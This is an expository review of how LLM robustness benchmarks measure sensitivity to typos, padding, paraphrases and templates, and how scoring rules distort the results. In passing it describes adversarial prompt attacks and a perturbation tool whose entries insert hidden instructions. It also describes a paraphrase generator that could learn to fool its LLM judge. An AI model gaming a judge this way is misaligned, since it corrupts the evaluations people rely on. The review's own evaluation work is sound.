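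GPT-5's results also look odd, because its score was between 68.3 and 70.4 under ten of the fifteen perturbations, including ones as different as a persona and a split word. Ten separate effects would be unlikely to match so closely. A difference in how the clean and perturbed tests were run could explain the pattern, but Romanou and colleagues ran each condition only once, so we can't tell from their data. They also set GPT-5 to minimal reasoning, which may have made it more sensitive to perturbations than it is in normal use.

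Most gaps between models within a column are too small to support a ranking. Recalculating the averages with different draws of the six exams gave a 95% interval of 4.08 to 17.22 points for GPT-5's word-level drop.

Worked examples, which helped in PromptRobust, had mixed effects here. They reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy loss from quotation marks from 6.65 to 4.17 points, but increased Qwen3-32B's loss from typos from 7.54 to 18.26 points. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step raised its accuracy, but its average loss across three word-level changes fell only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

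Scores changed much more on the programming and maths tasks. On HumanEval, the programming test, word-level changes cut Llama-3.3-70B from 47.56% to 1.83% and Qwen3-32B from 37.20% to 0.92%. The models had copied the damage into their programs, writing "numbe r" where the code needed "number", so the programs wouldn't run. On GSM8K, the school maths test, padding cut Qwen3-32B from 65.05% to 20.47%, while added context raised Llama-3.3-70B from 53.75% to 65.58%. That improvement is suspect, because the same model solved 92% to 95% of clean GSM8K problems in the tests by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues. Brittlebench probably failed to credit many correct answers even on unperturbed problems, and the added context may just have changed how the model presented its answers.

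Most of these results come from testing each perturbation at only one strength. Romanou and colleagues varied the number of typos and padding characters for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos accumulated, rose and fell slightly with extra spaces and line breaks, and dropped more sharply at high counts of quotation marks. A test at a single strength can therefore make quotation marks look harmless or very damaging, depending on the number chosen.

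Real messages often have several faults at once. In a case study of Qwen3-8B on MMLU, pairs of perturbations usually lowered accuracy more than either one alone, and the largest drop was about 45 percentage points. The order of the perturbations also mattered. In an example from *perturber*, capitalising each word of "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", while merging first gives "Helloworld". The 45-point figure comes from one small model on one exam, so it is weak evidence of how larger models handle combined faults.

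### Typing noise, tokens and newer models

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues studied fewer changes in more detail. They replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, swapped two adjacent letters, or inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know". They mainly tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on yes/no reading questions (BoolQ), everyday physical reasoning (PIQA), choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) and GSM8K. Smaller tests added GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. The table gives average percentage accuracy over the four tasks when 10% of words contain errors.

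| Model | Clean | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4 | 68.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8 | 47.6 | 45.9 |

Fillers hardly affected the open models at any strength. Misspellings steadily lowered accuracy as they became more frequent, and with errors in 30% of words the average for the four open models fell from 74% to below 40%. Accuracy fell most on maths, which the researchers attribute to its need for precise numbers and multi-step reasoning. Guessing also limited the losses on the other tasks. With neighbouring-key errors in 30% of words, all four models scored between 45% and 51% on PIQA, which has two options per question, so guessing scores about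 50%.

A model reads text as tokens, which are words and word pieces. Typos may reduce accuracy because they break familiar words into unusual tokens, whereas "um" adds a familiar token and leaves the rest unchanged. The unusual tokens also drew a disproportionate share of attention, the weighting that determines how much each token influences the others. To find out which effect did the harm, the researchers gave models misspelled maths problems and restored the original tokens' representations, the original attention pattern, or both. Restoring both recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three of the four models. Restoring only the attention pattern reduced accuracy further in all four, though the result for Mistral-7B could be chance. The harm therefore seems to come from the combination of broken tokens and misdirected attention.

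Breaking up words does not always hurt performance. Simulated scanning errors broke words up more than typos did but barely affected Llama-3.3-70B. One suggested explanation is that models have seen such word fragments before.

The paper's control for prompt length is less convincing. Llama-3.1-8B solved 66.2% of 500 maths problems with harmless padding and 64.2% with keyboard errors at the same token length, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With swapped letters it solved 68.2%, but in the main experiment the same model scored 42.0% on the same task at the same nominal error rate. The paper does not explain this 26.2-point difference, which is larger than most effects that robustness benchmarks report.

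Some of the typos in maths problems also changed the question. In one analysis of swapped letters and digits, a correct answer became wrong 77% of the time when the swap changed a number and 33% of the time otherwise. If "14" becomes "41", a reader cannot tell what the original number was. Brittlebench does not add typos to equations or mathematical expressions.

Extended reasoning does not appear to remove GPT-5.4's problem with typos. The results also suggest that it makes typos more harmful, since the loss from neighbouring-key typos rose from 9.3 to 14.7 points with reasoning on. This is less certain because the tests used only 100 questions per task, so a score near 80% on one task has a margin of error of about 8 points. On HellaSwag, GPT-5.4 without reasoning even improved slightly with swapped letters, from 83% to 86%.

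Correcting the text first didn't reliably help either. A spell checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to keyboard errors on the yes/no questions, but lowered accuracy when letters were swapped. When Llama-3.1-8B rewrote its own prompts, its accuracy on these questions fell from 73% to 13% because it had altered the passages the questions were about.

Studies of other changes find smaller effects on recent models. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), adding irrelevant context moved the average accuracy of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 by at most 2.1 points, although some individual answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French text. At its high setting, average losses ranged from 0.63 to 1.79 points. Keyboard typos were the most harmful change and lowered scores by 0.89 to 4.02 points. All these studies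 predate Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

### Whether a longer list covers more

Romanou and colleagues compare Brittlebench with eleven earlier works by ticking which of five types of perturbation each one covers: word-level, prompt-level, instruction-level, paraphrasing and task-specific. Brittlebench gets all five ticks, and no other work gets more than three. The categories mix the part of the input with the kind of change, so some entries are strange. PromptBench, the software library that grew out of PromptRobust, gets a tick only for instructions, although four of PromptRobust's seven attacks alter characters or words. Cao and colleagues get no tick for paraphrasing, although their benchmark consists entirely of paraphrased requests. Brittlebench never reorders or relabels the answer options, although Kamal and colleagues found that both changes disturbed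 answers more than paraphrases did.

The number of perturbation types in a benchmark depends on how narrowly each type is defined. TrustGen has 14 types in eight categories: spelling mistakes, emojis, hashtags and mentions, spaced-out capitals, mixed languages, distracting text, broken grammar and obscure words. The total seems to include six kinds of spelling mistake and two kinds of language mixing. The results table combines all 14 types into one score for each model and question format, so readers can't tell from it which types affect performance.

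*perturber* has the longest list, with 68 entries in 11 families. One entry returns the text unchanged, as a reference, and eight fall outside the tool's own definition of a robustness test, for example because they insert hidden instructions, which leaves 59. Six of these rewrite JSON schemas, which specify the format of structured data and seldom appear in ordinary questions. Others are opposites, such as turning emoticons into emojis and emojis into emoticons. The list also includes changes that few people would make by accident, such as replacing Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones.

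Testing more perturbations helps find weaknesses, but it doesn't by itself give a better estimate of what users experience. If a benchmark reports the worst result in a group, as Brittlebench does, adding a perturbation to the group can increase the reported drop but not reduce it. If a benchmark averages over all its perturbations, splitting one kind of change into several gives that kind more weight. With equal weights, TrustGen's six types of spelling mistake would count for 43% of the total, however often users misspell words.

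An estimate for ordinary use would weight each change by its frequency:

*expected loss* = Σ *p*ₖ*d*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is the share of real prompts with fault *k* and *d*ₖ is the drop that the fault causes. (This treats each prompt as having at most one fault.) In *WaLLM* (2025), a study of a WhatsApp chatbot, 9% of freely typed queries contained spelling errors. If each of those errors cost as much as Brittlebench's typos cost GPT-5, the average loss over all queries would be 0.09 × 9.32, or about 0.8 points. The true figure could well be lower, since Brittlebench's typos are so dense. The estimate of frequency is fragile too, because eight of the chatbot's 96 users typed 83% of the free-form queries. An average would also conceal a much larger loss for people who misspell words often.

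None of these catalogues includes such weights. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) partly addresses this by taking misspellings from the revision histories of Wikipedia articles. People really made these errors, but the researchers still choose how many to insert.

Real prompts can also differ from benchmark questions in ways that the lists miss. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) examined 1,000 queries to a working Danish system that retrieves documents before answering. Only 21.0% were well-formed sentences, while 40.4% were strings of keywords and 8.8% were single words. None of TrustGen, Brittlebench and *perturber* includes a change that reduces a question to a few keywords; the closest change is deleting stop words. However, people may write more fully to a general chatbot than to a search-based system.

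## Whether a changed prompt still asks the same question

One clean prompt in TREvaL is "what is the meaning of veronica in english?", and Beaver-7B replied that Veronica is a female name meaning "true image". The mildest level of misspelling changed the prompt to "what ismthe meaning of vejonica in engligh?", and the model replied that Vejonica is a small village in Serbia with around 200 people. The reward model that grades the answers rated the second one 27.66% lower, which Wang and colleagues count as a loss of robustness.

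The model may have done nothing wrong by switching subject. J is not next to R on a keyboard, so a reader has no obvious reason to correct "vejonica" to "veronica", and asking what an unfamiliar word means in English is reasonable. The model may have invented the village, but that would be a different fault. Heavy word swapping produced "veronica the is meaning of what in english?", and the model explained that "what" is a pronoun. Its rating fell by 49.17%, although the new prompt does contain the words "meaning of what in english". Wang and colleagues assume, without testing, that their perturbations keep the meaning for a human reader.

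In a much clearer example from *perturber*, a model correctly chose wind when asked which of four options is not a form of precipitation, but chose snow when the question began "Which off the following". The misspelled question has only one sensible reading and the options stayed the same, so choosing snow was a real error.

A drop in score shows fragility only if the correct answer survives the change, because the scorer still compares the reply with the original answer. Suppose that a share *q* of the perturbed items have lost their original answer. If these items were no harder than the others to begin with, then

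*measured drop* = (1 − *q*)(*a* − *v*) + *q*(*a* − *b*),

where *a* is the clean accuracy, *v* is the accuracy on perturbed items that are still valid, and *b* is how often replies to the invalid items happen to match the old answers. For a perfectly robust model, *v* equals *a* and the first term disappears, but the second remains. With a clean accuracy of 80%, 10% invalid items and a match rate of 25%, this model would appear to lose 5.5 points.

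### What the checks measure

Invalid items are a particular risk when a program searches for edits that make a model fail. Changing the question is an easy way to make the original answer wrong, so the search tends to find edits that change it. This probably helps explain why about 90% of the examples generated for Adversarial GLUE were unsuitable. Adversarial GLUE therefore filtered its examples before publication.

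The remaining examples are still hard. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 81.5% on ordinary items from five of the tasks and 66.9% on the Adversarial GLUE versions. The drop ranged from 1.7 points on one set of inference questions to 32.6 points on film reviews. The comparison is rough because the ordinary items are a general sample, not the original versions of the perturbed items.

Other benchmarks also check their perturbations, but they ask different questions about them.

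| Source | What the check asks | Who or what checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Is the changed instruction an acceptable equivalent? | Five people, 100 instructions | More than 85% acceptable on average |
| Romanou and colleagues | Does the question keep its correct answer and the information needed to reach it? | GPT-5, 2,400 items; three experts on a smaller sample | GPT-5 passed 99.8% |
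| *perturber* | Do the two texts mean the same? | Llama-3.3-70B, 313 pairs | 0.74 for word-level changes, 0.67 for all changes within the tool's scope |

In the main text of PromptRobust, Zhu and colleagues say that at least 85% of subjects found the prompts acceptable. The figure is an average over all the volunteers and attacks, excluding the two attacks that only add text to the end of the instruction. It can't be a share of the volunteers, because there were only five: four would be 80% and all five would be 100%.

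The printed verdicts suggest that the volunteers judged how natural the wording was as well as whether the prompt still set the same task. They accepted "analyze the Tgiven sentence and deciRe if it is grammXatically correct", which is misspelled but clear. They rejected an instruction to "pause between 'positive' and 'negative'" where the original said "choose". But they accepted "Resolve the following mathematical answer", where the original said "question". They also rejected "prescribes your rebuttal to the multiple-choice item", although the rest of that instruction still listed the four letters to choose from, so a model could have worked out what to do.

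Romanou and colleagues' test is closer to what a robustness score needs, because it directly concerns the answer. It works well for exams, which have an answer key, but is hard to apply to requests for advice or stories. GPT-5 checked 100 items for each combination of the six exams and the four riskiest changes: typos, deleted stop words, merged words and split words. It found five failures in 2,400 checks. In some failures of this kind, deleting "of" or "to" made the relation between two quantities ambiguous.

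The three experts seem to have been stricter than GPT-5. They labelled 35 items for each combination and agreed with one another on 89.2% of them. A disagreement means that at least one expert thought the change did some damage, so more than a tenth of the items must have drawn an objection. The experts' labels matched GPT-5's 94.0% of the time. Since GPT-5 passed almost everything, most of the mismatches were probably items that it passed and the experts failed, which suggests a failure rate nearer 6% than 0.2%.

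Under the formula above, with a match rate of 25%, a 6% failure rate would account for about 3 of the 9.32 points that GPT-5 lost to typos. It would not explain Claude Opus 4.5's largest loss, 6.49 points, because that came from random runs of spaces, which leave every letter of the question in place.

Romanou and colleagues asked three experts to rate the quality of paraphrases from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. The researchers mixed in some deliberately poor paraphrases to make sure the experts used the whole scale. High ratings are reassuring, but they don't directly test whether the answer stayed the same.

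*perturber* measures whether a changed prompt keeps the same meaning, which is a stricter standard than whether it keeps the same correct answer. An emotional appeal at the start of an exam question doesn't alter the correct option, so Brittlebench treats it as meaning-preserving, but the judge in *perturber* often treated such framing as a change to the message. The rate of 0.74 for word-level changes therefore doesn't mean that 26% of them change the correct answer.

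Changes to layout, padding and conventions such as quotation marks all had a same-meaning rate of 1.00. Character-level changes scored low, even though people can usually still read the text. Some of those low scores may reflect the judge's difficulty with typos, since the judge, Llama-3.3-70B, lost 7.49 points to them when Romanou and colleagues tested it. The judge did usually detect changes in content, giving a rate of only 0.15 to a control group of perturbations that make such changes, for example by inserting hidden instructions. All these rates are rough because they come from six input texts.

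### Why *perturber* also measures edit distance

An LLM judge might rate two texts as having the same meaning just because they look nearly identical. To guard against this, *perturber* also reports edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into the other, as a share of the text's length. The median was 0.13 for character-level changes and reached 0.52 for rewrites by a language model. A high same-meaning rate is more informative when more of the text has changed.

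The developer also considered embedding similarity, which compares texts as lists of numbers. Its correlation with the judge's verdicts was 0.57, so it would have added less independent information than edit distance, whose correlation was −0.37. The paper calls edit distance nearly independent of the verdicts, which is a little generous, since larger edits tended to get fewer same-meaning verdicts.

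Edit distance can't show whether a changed prompt kept its meaning. The "vejonica" prompt differs from the original by three characters out of 43, a distance of only 0.07. High embedding similarity isn't sufficient evidence either. Romanou and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.962 for their perturbations, but this may partly reflect how little of the text changed. PromptRobust's word-replacement attacks also had to meet a similarity threshold, but still produced instructions that the volunteers rejected.

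### Whether invalid items change the results

Benchmark designers can test the importance of invalid items by removing them and recalculating the scores. Zhu and colleagues did this and concluded that the drops were still large. Their printed averages even suggest that filtering made five of the seven attacks look more harmful, but those averages are inexact. Plain means over the 13 datasets show a smaller drop for every attack after filtering:

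| Attack | All prompts | Unacceptable prompts removed |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 26% | 22% |
| DeepWordBug | 20% | 19% |
| TextFooler | 34% | 29% |
| BertAttack | 35% | 30% |
| CheckList | 16% | 16% |
| StressTest | 14% | 13% |
| Semantic | 29% | 23% |

CheckList's drop shrank by less than one point. By these figures, unacceptable prompts account for a modest part of the drop in performance, but filtering can't be the only difference between the two sets of results, because results also changed for CheckList and StressTest, attacks the volunteers never judged. On one set of duplicate sentences, CheckList's drop went from 24% to 13%.

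Invalid items may matter less for ranking models than for measuring how far their scores fall. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write about 5,000 rewordings of task instructions. A team member checked each one for coherence and relevance to the task, and accepted 90.00% of those for LMENTRY, a set of simple language tasks such as writing a word without a given letter, and 84.47% of those for the harder tasks in BIG-bench Hard. A second person checked 375 of the instructions and mostly agreed.

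Mizrahi and colleagues then ranked the models with and without the incorrect rewordings. They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the order is identical and −1 when it is reversed. The average ranged from 0.948 to 0.991, depending on the tasks and on whether they ranked models by their best score, their average score or a combination of the two. With 16 models, the lowest average corresponds to about 3 of the 120 pairs changing places. These averages omit one task on which the rankings agreed less well, which the researchers attribute mostly to an error in LMENTRY's scoring program. They conclude that checking automatic paraphrases by hand may be unnecessary.

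This is good evidence for the kinds of score they tested. A model's best score seldom comes from a faulty instruction, and averaging over roughly 200 instructions dilutes the effect of faulty ones. But when a benchmark reports the worst score, a single faulty paraphrase can determine the result. If 10% of paraphrases are faulty and the faults are independent, a set of ten contains at least one faulty paraphrase 65% of the time. Cao and colleagues look for the worst of eleven wordings in RobustAlpacaEval, so they had good reason to check every paraphrase by hand.

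The finding also concerns rankings by performance, and rankings by robustness could be more sensitive to invalid items. A model with a high clean score loses more points to these items because it has more correct answers to lose. With 6% invalid items and a match rate of 25%, Qwen3-32B would lose about 3.4 points on Brittlebench's exams and Llama-3.1-8B about 1.1, even if both were perfectly robust. That 2.3-point difference is almost as large as the full range of word-level drops among the eight models that Romanou and colleagues tested (6.49 to 9.42).

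### Counting only confirmed failures

Another option is to check each failure as it occurs. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases of factual questions that make other models answer wrongly. They start with questions the tested model answers correctly, and count a failure only if the model answers the paraphrase wrongly and an LLM judge confirms that the paraphrase is equivalent to the original.

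Under this rule, a single paraphrase made GPT-5 fail on 6.20% of the TruthfulQA questions it had originally answered correctly. When each question had five paraphrases, at least one made it fail on 14.57%. The corresponding rates for DeepSeek-V3, an older open model, were 41.69% and 54.22%.

If the judge approves a paraphrase that changes the question's meaning, a sensible answer to the new question counts as a failure, and the model looks more fragile than it is. Rejecting a sound paraphrase can have the opposite effect, because a real failure may go uncounted while the question stays in the total. The judge rejected about 12.5% of the paraphrases that the larger version of the generator wrote for TruthfulQA, which is enough to matter.

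Wrongly approved paraphrases matter more when a model seldom fails. GPT-5 answered 645 of the original TruthfulQA questions correctly, so its 6.20% failure rate amounts to 40 failures. If the judge wrongly approved paraphrases for 2% of the 645 questions, up to 13 of those failures could be due to paraphrases that changed the question. The same error rate would matter little for DeepSeek-V3, which fails more often.

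The training method could also make such errors more frequent. The generator earns its full reward when the judge approves a paraphrase and the tested model answers it wrongly. A paraphrase that changes the question too subtly for the judge to notice can meet both conditions, so training may teach the generator to write such paraphrases. Yu and colleagues report that further analyses point to unstable factual answers rather than changes in meaning. GPT-5 fails so rarely that people could also check its result directly by reading all 40 paraphrases beside the original questions.

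## Scoring answers against a known correct answer

Most benchmarks grade closed and short-answer questions by heuristic scoring, which applies fixed rules to each reply. These rules take little compute and give repeatable results, but they depend on the form of a reply as well as its content. A new template often changes the form, and the grading program may then fail to recognise a correct reply. The score can therefore fall even when the perturbed question has the same correct answer as the original and the model gives that answer.

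### How the rules work and fail

The simplest rule is text matching. A program puts the reply and the reference answer into a standard form, usually by removing capitals, punctuation and articles, and checks whether they are identical. A more lenient version gives partial credit for shared words:

*F1* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference and *R* is the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply. Suppose the reference is "50 years" and the model gives exactly that reply under one template, for a score of 1. Under another template it writes "Fifty years". Only "years" matches, so *P* and *R* are both 0.5 and the score falls to 0.5. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, use this pair to illustrate the problem. Under exact matching, the second reply would score zero.

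Answer extraction is meant for longer replies. A program looks for a phrase that usually introduces the final answer, takes the letter or number that follows, and compares it with the answer key. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes a program for multiple-choice exams that tries five text patterns in order. The first is the word "answer", then a colon or space, then a letter. It works on "Answer: C". But if the reply template is "The answer is C", the pattern as printed picks up the "i" of "is", and the program records a correct reply as option I. The error probably had little effect in that study, because GPT-4o-mini also read each reply and its reading took precedence.

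Programs also need a fallback for replies that fit no pattern. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, labelled A to J. Its standard program falls back on the last standalone capital letter from A to J, so it would read "C is the one I would choose" as the answer I. *ABCD* (2026) reports that most models used the expected "answer is" wording in more than 95% of their replies, but two DeepSeek models did so in only about 70% to 80%. A poor fallback would therefore lower some models' scores more than others'. Adding more rules does not fully solve the problem. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) used 12 patterns and several fallbacks, and extraction errors were still common.

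Option-probability scoring doesn't require a written reply. For a question *q* with options *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, a program calculates how probable the model finds each option as the next piece of text, and takes the most probable one as the model's answer:

*prediction* = the option *i* with the highest log *P*(*a*ᵢ | *q*).

The program may compare the full text of the options or only their letters. If it compares letters, it looks only at the first token of the reply. Suppose the correct answer is C and the template ends with "Response:". The model is likely to begin with "C", and the program marks it right. But suppose the template tells the model to reply in the form "I have chosen option C". The model will begin with "I", which isn't an option, so the program compares the small probabilities left over for A, B, C and D. A could have the highest simply because many English sentences start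 with "A". The program would then mark the model wrong, even though the model was about to write the correct answer.

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes both parts of this failure, in which a reply starts with something other than a letter or with a letter that is really an ordinary word. *My Answer is C* (2024) shows a model whose most probable first letter was C but whose written answer was A. Strict format instructions make answers easier to extract, but Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) found in *Right Answer, Wrong Score* that models reason better when they can write freely.

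### Grading the same questions with a judge

Hua and colleagues asked how much of the template sensitivity reported in earlier work comes from errors like these. They tested four small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash), all now old.

Three of their six benchmarks are closed: ARC-Challenge (the harder ARC questions), OpenbookQA (elementary science) and GPQA Diamond (a subset of GPQA). The other three have short answers: NarrativeQA (plots of books and films), MATH (competition problems) and SimpleQA (facts). The researchers used GPT-4o to write 12 templates for each benchmark, with the closed benchmarks sharing one set. The templates vary the instruction, the option labels and the reply format, but not the questions.

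For the closed benchmarks, the heuristic was option-probability scoring, which they applied only to the four open models. They used word overlap for NarrativeQA and answer extraction for MATH, and had no heuristic for SimpleQA. They then used an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to check whether each written reply matched the correct answer, given the question. This is much easier than judging a reply without a correct answer.

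To measure how stable the rankings were, they ranked the models under each template and calculated Spearman's rank correlation for every pair of templates. Like Kendall's tau, it runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. The table gives the averages.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Heuristic scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
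| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On SimpleQA, which only the judge graded, the average was 0.81 for all seven models.

Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge shows how badly a heuristic can fail. Under option-probability scoring, it ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When the judge graded the answers, accuracy averaged 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.005. Guessing would score 0.25 on questions with four options, so under the worst template, a model that could answer nine questions in ten scored no better than chance. One possible reason is that four of the 12 templates number the options instead of lettering them. If the program still looked for letters, it would be comparing labels that didn't match the options, but the paper doesn't specify which labels the program compared.

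Older models showed the same pattern. Llama-2-7B-Chat's average accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.56 when the judge graded its answers, and its standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.02. Some of the large losses that earlier benchmarks reported for models of that generation may therefore be due to grading errors.

The judge seems reliable for this task. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge gave nearly the same results. Three students also graded 3,600 of the replies, and the researchers compared the students' majority verdicts with the judge's using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement and corrects for chance. Kappa was above 0.97 on four benchmarks, 0.86 on MATH and 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where the students also disagreed more with one another.

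On MATH, good rules can score answers as well as a judge can. The scoring program extracts the final answer, simplifies it algebraically and checks whether it is equivalent to the reference, so 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar program that looks for an explicit "final answer" before trying weaker cues. Those cues could pick up a number from the middle of the working, but a manual check of the items found no such errors.

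Still, MATH was an easy test of the rules. Its templates differ mainly in headings such as "Problem" and "Task", and only eight of the 12 pairs of headings are distinct. Each prompt also included worked examples, which probably showed the models how to mark their final answers. Rules that work here could fail when a template changes the form of the reply.

### Whether prompt sensitivity is an artifact

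Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts may come more from the way researchers grade answers than from weaknesses in the models. Their results are good evidence that option-probability scoring can greatly exaggerate the effect of a template on average accuracy, but weaker evidence about why it does. On the closed benchmarks, the judge graded replies the models had written, while the heuristic used probabilities without any written reply. Some of the improvement may therefore come from letting the models write, and perhaps reason, before answering. Applying an extraction rule to the same replies would separate the effect of the grading method from the effect of letting the models write.

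Some rankings were unstable even with the judge. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation was still only 0.50 for the four open models. It was 0.90 for all seven models, but this may be because the commercial models are well ahead of the open ones and seldom change places with them. A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that any of the models is fragile, because models with nearly equal scores can swap places after very small changes.

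A larger problem is that an average can stay the same while many individual answers change. For each benchmark, the students graded one model's replies to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The table gives the share of questions on which the replies were either all correct or all wrong.

| Benchmark | Model | Same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
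| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| All six | Both | 73% |

Hua and colleagues take these figures as further evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. But the figures also mean that 27% of the questions, and nearly half of those from GPQA Diamond, were answered correctly under one template and incorrectly under another. Some of these changes may not be real, since the students were told to mark ambiguous replies as wrong, and 50 questions is a small sample.

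Gemma-2's tiny standard deviation on ARC-Challenge doesn't rule out such changes. Imagine a test of 1,000 questions on which 140 answers, the 14% that changed in the students' sample, are right or wrong at random under each template. The standard deviation of the average would be

√(140 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 1,000 ≈ 0.006,

which is about what the judge's grades showed. The gains and losses nearly cancel out, but a user who asks one of those 140 questions could still get a right or wrong answer depending on the template.

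Rewording the questions can also change a model's answers without changing its accuracy much. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions and let them answer freely. Accuracy usually moved by no more than 5 points, and never by more than 7.3. GPT-4.1 answered 94.0% of the original GSM8K problems correctly, and its most common answer across the different wordings was correct 93.6% of the time, but it gave conflicting answers to 15% of the problems.

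Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both for the original questions and for its most common verdict across wordings, although the two verdicts differed on 23% of the questions. Answers were graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so these mismatches can include changes from a wrong answer to no answer. Some mismatches must be of this kind, because Qwen3-0.6B answered no SimpleQA questions correctly and still had a mismatch rate of 9%.

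Brittlebench tests changes that Hua and colleagues did not, such as typos and padding. On its multiple-choice exams, Romanou and colleagues had models write a reply and put the chosen letter inside a tag. The word-level losses of 6 to 9 points therefore can't come from option-probability scoring. They could still come from answer extraction, because a program reads only the text inside the tag and gives no credit for a correct answer elsewhere in the reply. This may be why some of Llama-3.1-8B's scores were lower than guessing should achieve.

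The separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 gives clearer evidence because it excluded every question for which extraction had failed. Three word-level changes (typos, deleted stop words and runs of spaces) still lowered the model's score by 2.79 points without step-by-step reasoning. Failed extractions can't explain that drop, though a few of the altered questions may have lost their original meaning. In the main results, the same three changes lowered the model's score by 5.11 points on average. Failed extractions may account for part of the difference, but the two analyses also appear to weight the exams differently.

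The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, and they mostly agree where they overlap. With Brittlebench's paraphrases, for instance, seven of its eight models lost less than 1.2 points. Hua and colleagues show that a poor scoring rule can make a harmless change of template appear to reduce accuracy sharply. Romanou and colleagues show that typos and similar damage lower accuracy even without option-probability scoring, and for one strong model even without extraction failures. It is still unclear how much of the open models' large losses from padding comes from unreadable replies. Regrading the saved replies with a judge that sees the correct answers would show this.

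### Scoring several phrasings of each option

Researchers still use option-probability scoring because it takes little compute and works on models that have not yet learned to follow instructions. But when the options are full phrases, the result depends on the exam author's wording. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) propose ParaEval, a method to reduce this dependence, in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*

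For each option, right or wrong, Claude Opus 4.6 writes five alternative phrasings. A program removes duplicates and any phrasing that also matches another option, then gives each option the score of its most probable phrasing:

*score*ᵢ = the highest value of log *P*(*a*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ | *q*) over all phrasings *j*, including the original.

The option with the highest score is the model's answer. The next table shows how this changed a small model's answer to a question about identifying minerals. Scores closer to zero are better.

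| Option | Original score | Best score | Best phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile (correct) | −28.9 | −10.6 | "Streak test" |
| Heat the mineral until it melts | −14.7 | −12.1 | "Melt it" |
| Dip the mineral in acid | −13.9 | −13.7 | "Acid dip" |
| Weigh the mineral | −11.6 | −11.6 | Original |

The correct option originally had the worst score by a wide margin, partly because of its length. The score is the sum of the logarithms of each token's probability, so every extra token makes it more negative. The new phrasing is shorter, but it may also give the model a hint that the original didn't contain, because "streak test" is the technical name for a way of identifying minerals.

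To test whether ParaEval removes score differences due only to wording, the researchers trained English models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on a collection of web documents, and Spanish models of the same sizes on a machine translation of those documents. They then tested each model on exams in its own language. If the translation preserved the content, most of any difference in scores should come from the test rather than the training data. The table gives the English model's lead in percentage points, first under standard scoring and then under ParaEval.

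| Benchmark | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.82 → −0.16 | 1.30 → 0.30 | 1.60 → 0.50 |
| ARC-Easy | 2.30 → 0.28 | 0.34 → 0.04 | 0.08 → 0.04 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.14 → 0.03 | 1.88 → 0.51 | 0.80 → 0.50 |
| MMLU | 2.68 → 0.49 | 3.80 → 0.52 | 3.40 → 0.40 |

A second experiment compared two English models, one trained on ordinary documents and the other on documents translated into Spanish and back, which changed the wording but kept most of the content. ParaEval reduced the ordinary model's lead on ARC-Easy from 2.3 points to 0.1. On HellaSwag, it turned a 4.4-point lead into a 1.3-point deficit, so it can also overcorrect.

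The effect was smaller on large models. On ARC-Challenge, ParaEval reduced the English lead over Spanish from 7.3 points to 6.3 for Llama-3.1-70B, and from 4.4 to 3.1 for Qwen2.5-72B. These models were not trained on matched English and Spanish data, so the remaining gaps could reflect real differences in ability between the two languages.

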